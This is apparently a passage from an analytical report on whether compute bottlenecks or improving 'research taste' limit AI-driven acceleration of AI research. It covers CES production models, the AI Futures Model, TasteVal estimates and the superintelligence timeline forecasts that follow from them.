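These ceilings also depend heavily on the weights. At *ρ* = −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and rises to 243 if it has one third. A commenter on Davidson's essay imagines a world with today's compute but only one, rather slow, AI researcher. With equal weights, the formula would cap progress at a few times that researcher's pace even if billions of superintelligent colleagues joined, but real laboratories already progress much faster than that.

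A ceiling therefore means little until someone measures how much thinking and compute each contribute today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a laboratory minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. But laboratories publish too little about their spending for anyone to calculate these shares with confidence.

Researchers interviewed by Forethought guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster with 900 times as much thinking and compute growing as usual. In the formula with equal weights, a twofold speed-up implies a *ρ* of about −1, and a twentyfold one implies about −0.07. The interviews are therefore compatible with a ceiling on the speed-up anywhere from 2 to about 20,000.

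### Research taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, treats coding and research taste differently. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, automated coding helps a laboratory implement experiments faster, while better taste helps it set research directions, select experiments and learn from them. In simplified form, the main equations are:

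*X* = [*w* *L*^(0.5*ρ*) + (1 − *w*) *C*^(0.65*ρ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

research effort = *T* × *X*

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^*β*

*X* is the laboratory's output of experiments, *L* is coding labour, *C* is experiment compute and *T* is research taste. *S* is software efficiency, which rises when a laboratory can train an equally good model with less compute. The exponents 0.5 and 0.65 represent diminishing returns to more coders and more compute. The modellers' median for *ρ* is −0.155, so compute limits what coding can achieve. They are very unsure of that limit, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour. But taste is outside the brackets, so doubling it doubles research effort at any level of compute.

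*β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and the December 2025 version's central value was 0.315. Because ideas get harder to find, a one-time improvement in taste raises growth only temporarily. If taste doubled once and compute stayed fixed, software would at first improve twice as fast, but growth would return to its original rate by the time software was nine times as efficient.

To keep growth from slowing, taste has to keep improving. In the model, it improves with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste. With compute and coding held fixed, the growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*), so progress accelerates if *m* is greater than *β*. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of taste takes

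2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The central value of *m* was 0.248, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last and progress would slow down. But *m* was greater than *β* in 38% of Lifland's simulations.

### Where the taste numbers come from

The modellers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, meaning that each of their experiments is worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's. They assume a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. As effective compute grows, AI systems' taste improves on the same scale, and they replace the people they surpass. The laboratory's taste is the average taste of its remaining researchers, human and AI.

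Taste could follow a different curve, so the modellers checked theirs against a survey of 12 people. They compared the rise in taste per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the rise per standard deviation from the median to the top. A ratio of 1 would fit the curve exactly, and they got 1.01 assuming a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100. They advise taking these results "with a huge grain of salt", and the survey covers only the human range of taste.

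The forecasts depend on what happens beyond that range. One milestone in the model is a "superintelligent AI researcher", which is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, this system would have 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste. A commenter on the modellers' post had no idea whether anyone so far above the median could really find ideas 50 times better.

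The model sets an upper limit on taste, and AI taste levels off near it. The modellers report that this limit slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on how long it takes to reach superintelligence. In most of their simulations, then, neither compute nor the limits of intelligence stop taste from rising far above the best human level.

The same commenter suggests that averaging undervalues the very best people, because they set the direction for everyone else. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also doesn't model data as a separate bottleneck, and Lifland expects that including it would lengthen timelines a bit.

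### The same skill in two places

The table shows how much it matters where skill enters the equation. It uses Davidson's equal weights and *ρ* = −0.2, with compute and the number of researchers fixed. In the middle column, a researcher who is twice as skilled counts as two researchers.

| Skill relative to a median researcher | Pace if skill is inside the function | Pace if skill multiplies the result |
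|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 51 | 4.9 | 51 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Limited only by a separate cap on skill |

The theory of experimental design suggests that skill belongs inside the function when it only saves researchers' time. Suppose each round of research needs *a* days of thinking and *b* days of running. If thinking becomes *L* times faster and the runs *K* times faster, the number of rounds per day is

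1 / (*a*/*L* + *b*/*K*)

This is a constant-elasticity function with *ρ* = −1, so the running time of experiments caps the gain from faster thinking.

The effect of skill is better described as multiplication when it makes each run more informative. On the list of 1,000 ideas, testing 500 changes in each run instead of one raises the maximum information per run from 0.0071 to 0.90 bits. The gain per run is the same whether the laboratory has compute for a hundred runs or ten thousand, so more compute does not make the skill less useful. Better forecasts of which ideas will work have a similar effect.

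However, noise limits the gain from better design to 0.90 bits for a plan fixed in advance. In the experiment by Foster and colleagues, where an agent chose one program in fifteen, perfect foresight would have gained only about 1.4 times as much as pilot runs did. A model can therefore reasonably let skill multiply the value of experiments, as the AI Futures Model does, but only up to a limit that depends on the noise, the ideas available and how well researchers already choose. The AI Futures Model bases its multiplier on differences between people instead of on these quantities, which is a weakness.

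### The case for large gains

Davidson argues that estimates from other industries exaggerate the compute bottleneck in AI research because they mostly measure what happens when a factory adds workers, not when its workers become much smarter or think faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

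Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, probably because factories eventually reorganise to make use of extra workers. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. The estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so nobody knows whether the formula holds when the amount of thinking grows a thousandfold.

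Davidson's most important arguments are about experiments. Compute matters because experiments need it, and doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Researchers could also run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, design better ones, or work on things that need few experiments, such as the software that turns a model into an agent. Only one of these approaches has to succeed. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Even so, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

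Davidson's list probably overstates the gains, because laboratories already do many of these things. For example, proxy runs can cut the compute a search needs by a factor of eight, but most laboratories now use them. Davidson also writes that the difference between *ρ* = −0.2 and *ρ* = 0 matters little until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. But under his formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking already gives a tenfold speed-up at *ρ* = −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up at *ρ* = 0.

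Lifland adds that laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, a shift the AI Futures Model leaves out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from coding. Its author accepts that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

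### The case that compute or experience will bind

One researcher Forethought interviewed said experiments were already backlogged waiting for compute, so much more thinking would not speed things up enormously. Interviewees' estimates of the gain from moving experiments to smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher warned that some methods work only on large models, and suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

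Some also expected the gains to fade. One thought that three years' worth of progress would arrive ten times faster, but that ten years' worth would take three or four years. Sceptics explain this by saying that a laboratory can gain from better experiment design only once. After that, new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress at fixed compute slows.

Another objection, from a separate comment under the AI Futures post, is that taste depends on experiments. If researchers have to keep learning it from new results, compute limits their taste as well as the number of experiments they can run. The AI Futures Model instead ties taste to effective training compute, so taste can keep growing in the model even if the laboratory sees no more results than before.

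Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* suggests that part of the gap between ordinary and top researchers exists because the top ones know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. An AI system could learn a company's past results only once, so if much of the 3.7-fold gap comes from such knowledge, a system three times as far above the median would not have a 51-fold advantage.

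### Estimates that change sign

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace compute in AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). If the elasticity is above 1, *ρ* is positive and fixed compute doesn't cap progress. If it is 0, extra thinking doesn't help without extra compute.

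Whitfill and Wu use companies' responses to prices to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies now use far more of it per researcher. If what matters is the raw amount of compute, this suggests that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. But the largest models have grown too, so an experiment close to their size has become more expensive. Companies have kept paying for experiments despite the rising price. If research needs experiments of that size, this suggests that companies cannot easily replace them with thinking, and the estimated elasticity of substitution falls to about 0.

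They had to construct their figures for research compute and wages from limited data, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. The disagreement is about whether small runs can substitute for large ones. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can do fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require such experiments, but it doesn't show that small runs are always enough, since some improvements are worth far more at large scale. The elasticity probably differs between kinds of research.

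A laboratory could find out more by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this and two cheaper options. The laboratory could use AI labour in the experiment, or ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone does this, modellers have to guess or avoid the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves out experiment compute.

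### Putting TasteVal into the forecasts

Until 2026, the modellers had to guess how fast AI taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this guess with the growth of the compute multiplier they had measured on TasteVal. They expressed that growth per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general AI capability. They then ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026.

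| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

A modest change in the growth rate has a large effect because *m* and *β* are close in value. As a rough illustration with the December 2025 values, speeding up taste by the same ratio would raise *m* from 0.248 to 0.43, above the *β* of 0.315. Each doubling of taste would then take 17% less time than the one before, instead of 20% more.

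Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the growth since December 2025 continues, and that unmeasured parts of taste, such as the choice of problems, improve just as fast. They also assume that taste grows as quickly in frontier research, with its huge parallel runs, as on tasks that need one GPU and have fast, reliable scoring.

Even on TasteVal, the evidence for a faster rate than Kokotajlo assumed is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the estimate of 4.6 points per doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the 8 he assumed. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points.

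The result also depends on how the multiplier enters the model. Jaffe and Sherburn write that doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. But in the AI Futures Model, with its December 2025 defaults, doubling compute multiplies research effort by at most 2^0.65, a 57% increase, while doubling taste increases it by 100%. If Jaffe and Sherburn's description is right, taste in the model's sense doubles only every 7.1 ECI points, close to what Kokotajlo already assumed. Using the multiplier directly is easier to defend if it represents time saved, because a laboratory that reaches every result in half the time progresses twice as fast.

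The parameters change often. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in August that the modellers' timelines had shortened slightly. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### A second calculation with the same multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn also used their estimate in the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which gives the conditions under which AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as compute or staff. For that to happen under current estimates, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though the figure has been rising.

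The 9% does not separately include better choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn add it by assuming that a doubling every 4.6 points makes experiment compute 0.151 more productive per point, in logarithmic units. In a fully automated laboratory, progress then sustains itself if

0.151 × (share of spending on experiments) + *γ* × (share on AI researchers) > 0.154

where *γ* is how much one ECI point improves the work AI researchers do with a given amount of compute. Existing estimates put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. The condition holds for almost any division of spending if *γ* is above about 0.21, so it holds for most of that range.

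The condition is much harder to meet if people still do part of the work. If a third of spending goes to human researchers, even a *γ* of 0.3 is too low once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. Those are shares of compute, not of all spending, but they suggest that a laboratory with many human researchers would probably not meet the condition. The answer is also sensitive to the measured growth rate. Across the 95% interval, the 0.151 could be anything from 0.08 to 0.22.

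AI thinking also uses compute, so if total compute is fixed, a laboratory that uses more for thinking has less left for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

### From a theorem to a forecast

Each lower bound on runs applies to a fixed question, and a researcher can often ask an easier one, so the bounds are not limits on AI progress. With single-change runs and an adaptive plan, naming all ten helpful changes on the list of 1,000 takes about 12,000 runs, but finding one takes only about 360. A laboratory that needs one good recipe this month doesn't have to find all ten.

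The bounds also apply to the number of runs, not the compute each run uses, so a researcher can partly get around them with proxy runs that use little compute. Inventing a less biased proxy can get around them further.

Noise mainly limits the search for small improvements. A few small runs would have been enough to notice the Transformer's advantage, and the hard part was thinking of it. If a list of candidates lacks such an idea, even the best choice of experiments from that list can bring only limited gains, though the field could make larger ones by finding new ideas.

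So far there is little evidence that AI systems get around the bounds by inventing better candidates. Jaffe and Sherburn examined the 540 final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient tenth of attempts, and found no component new to the literature. The experts introduced none within 40 GPU-hours either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The growth measured by TasteVal therefore comes mostly from tuning and combining known methods better, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

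A fast-growing multiplier also doesn't show that the gains have no limit. Opus 5.5 divided its 40 hours into about 24 experiments. If the first, at average length, had matched the expert's final score, Opus 5.5's multiplier against that expert would have been about 24. If the multiplier doubled every three months, models would go from 2.3 to 24 in about ten months. They could exceed 24 by running shorter experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn can keep measuring progress by comparing new models with other models. But these later doublings would be a different kind of gain from those that models have made by catching up with people and overtaking them.

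One part of taste, predicting experimental results, shows a much slower trend. Models' average error in these predictions on TasteVal has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Noise sets a minimum error of at least 0.211. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap between the error of the simplest guess and that minimum by about October 2030.
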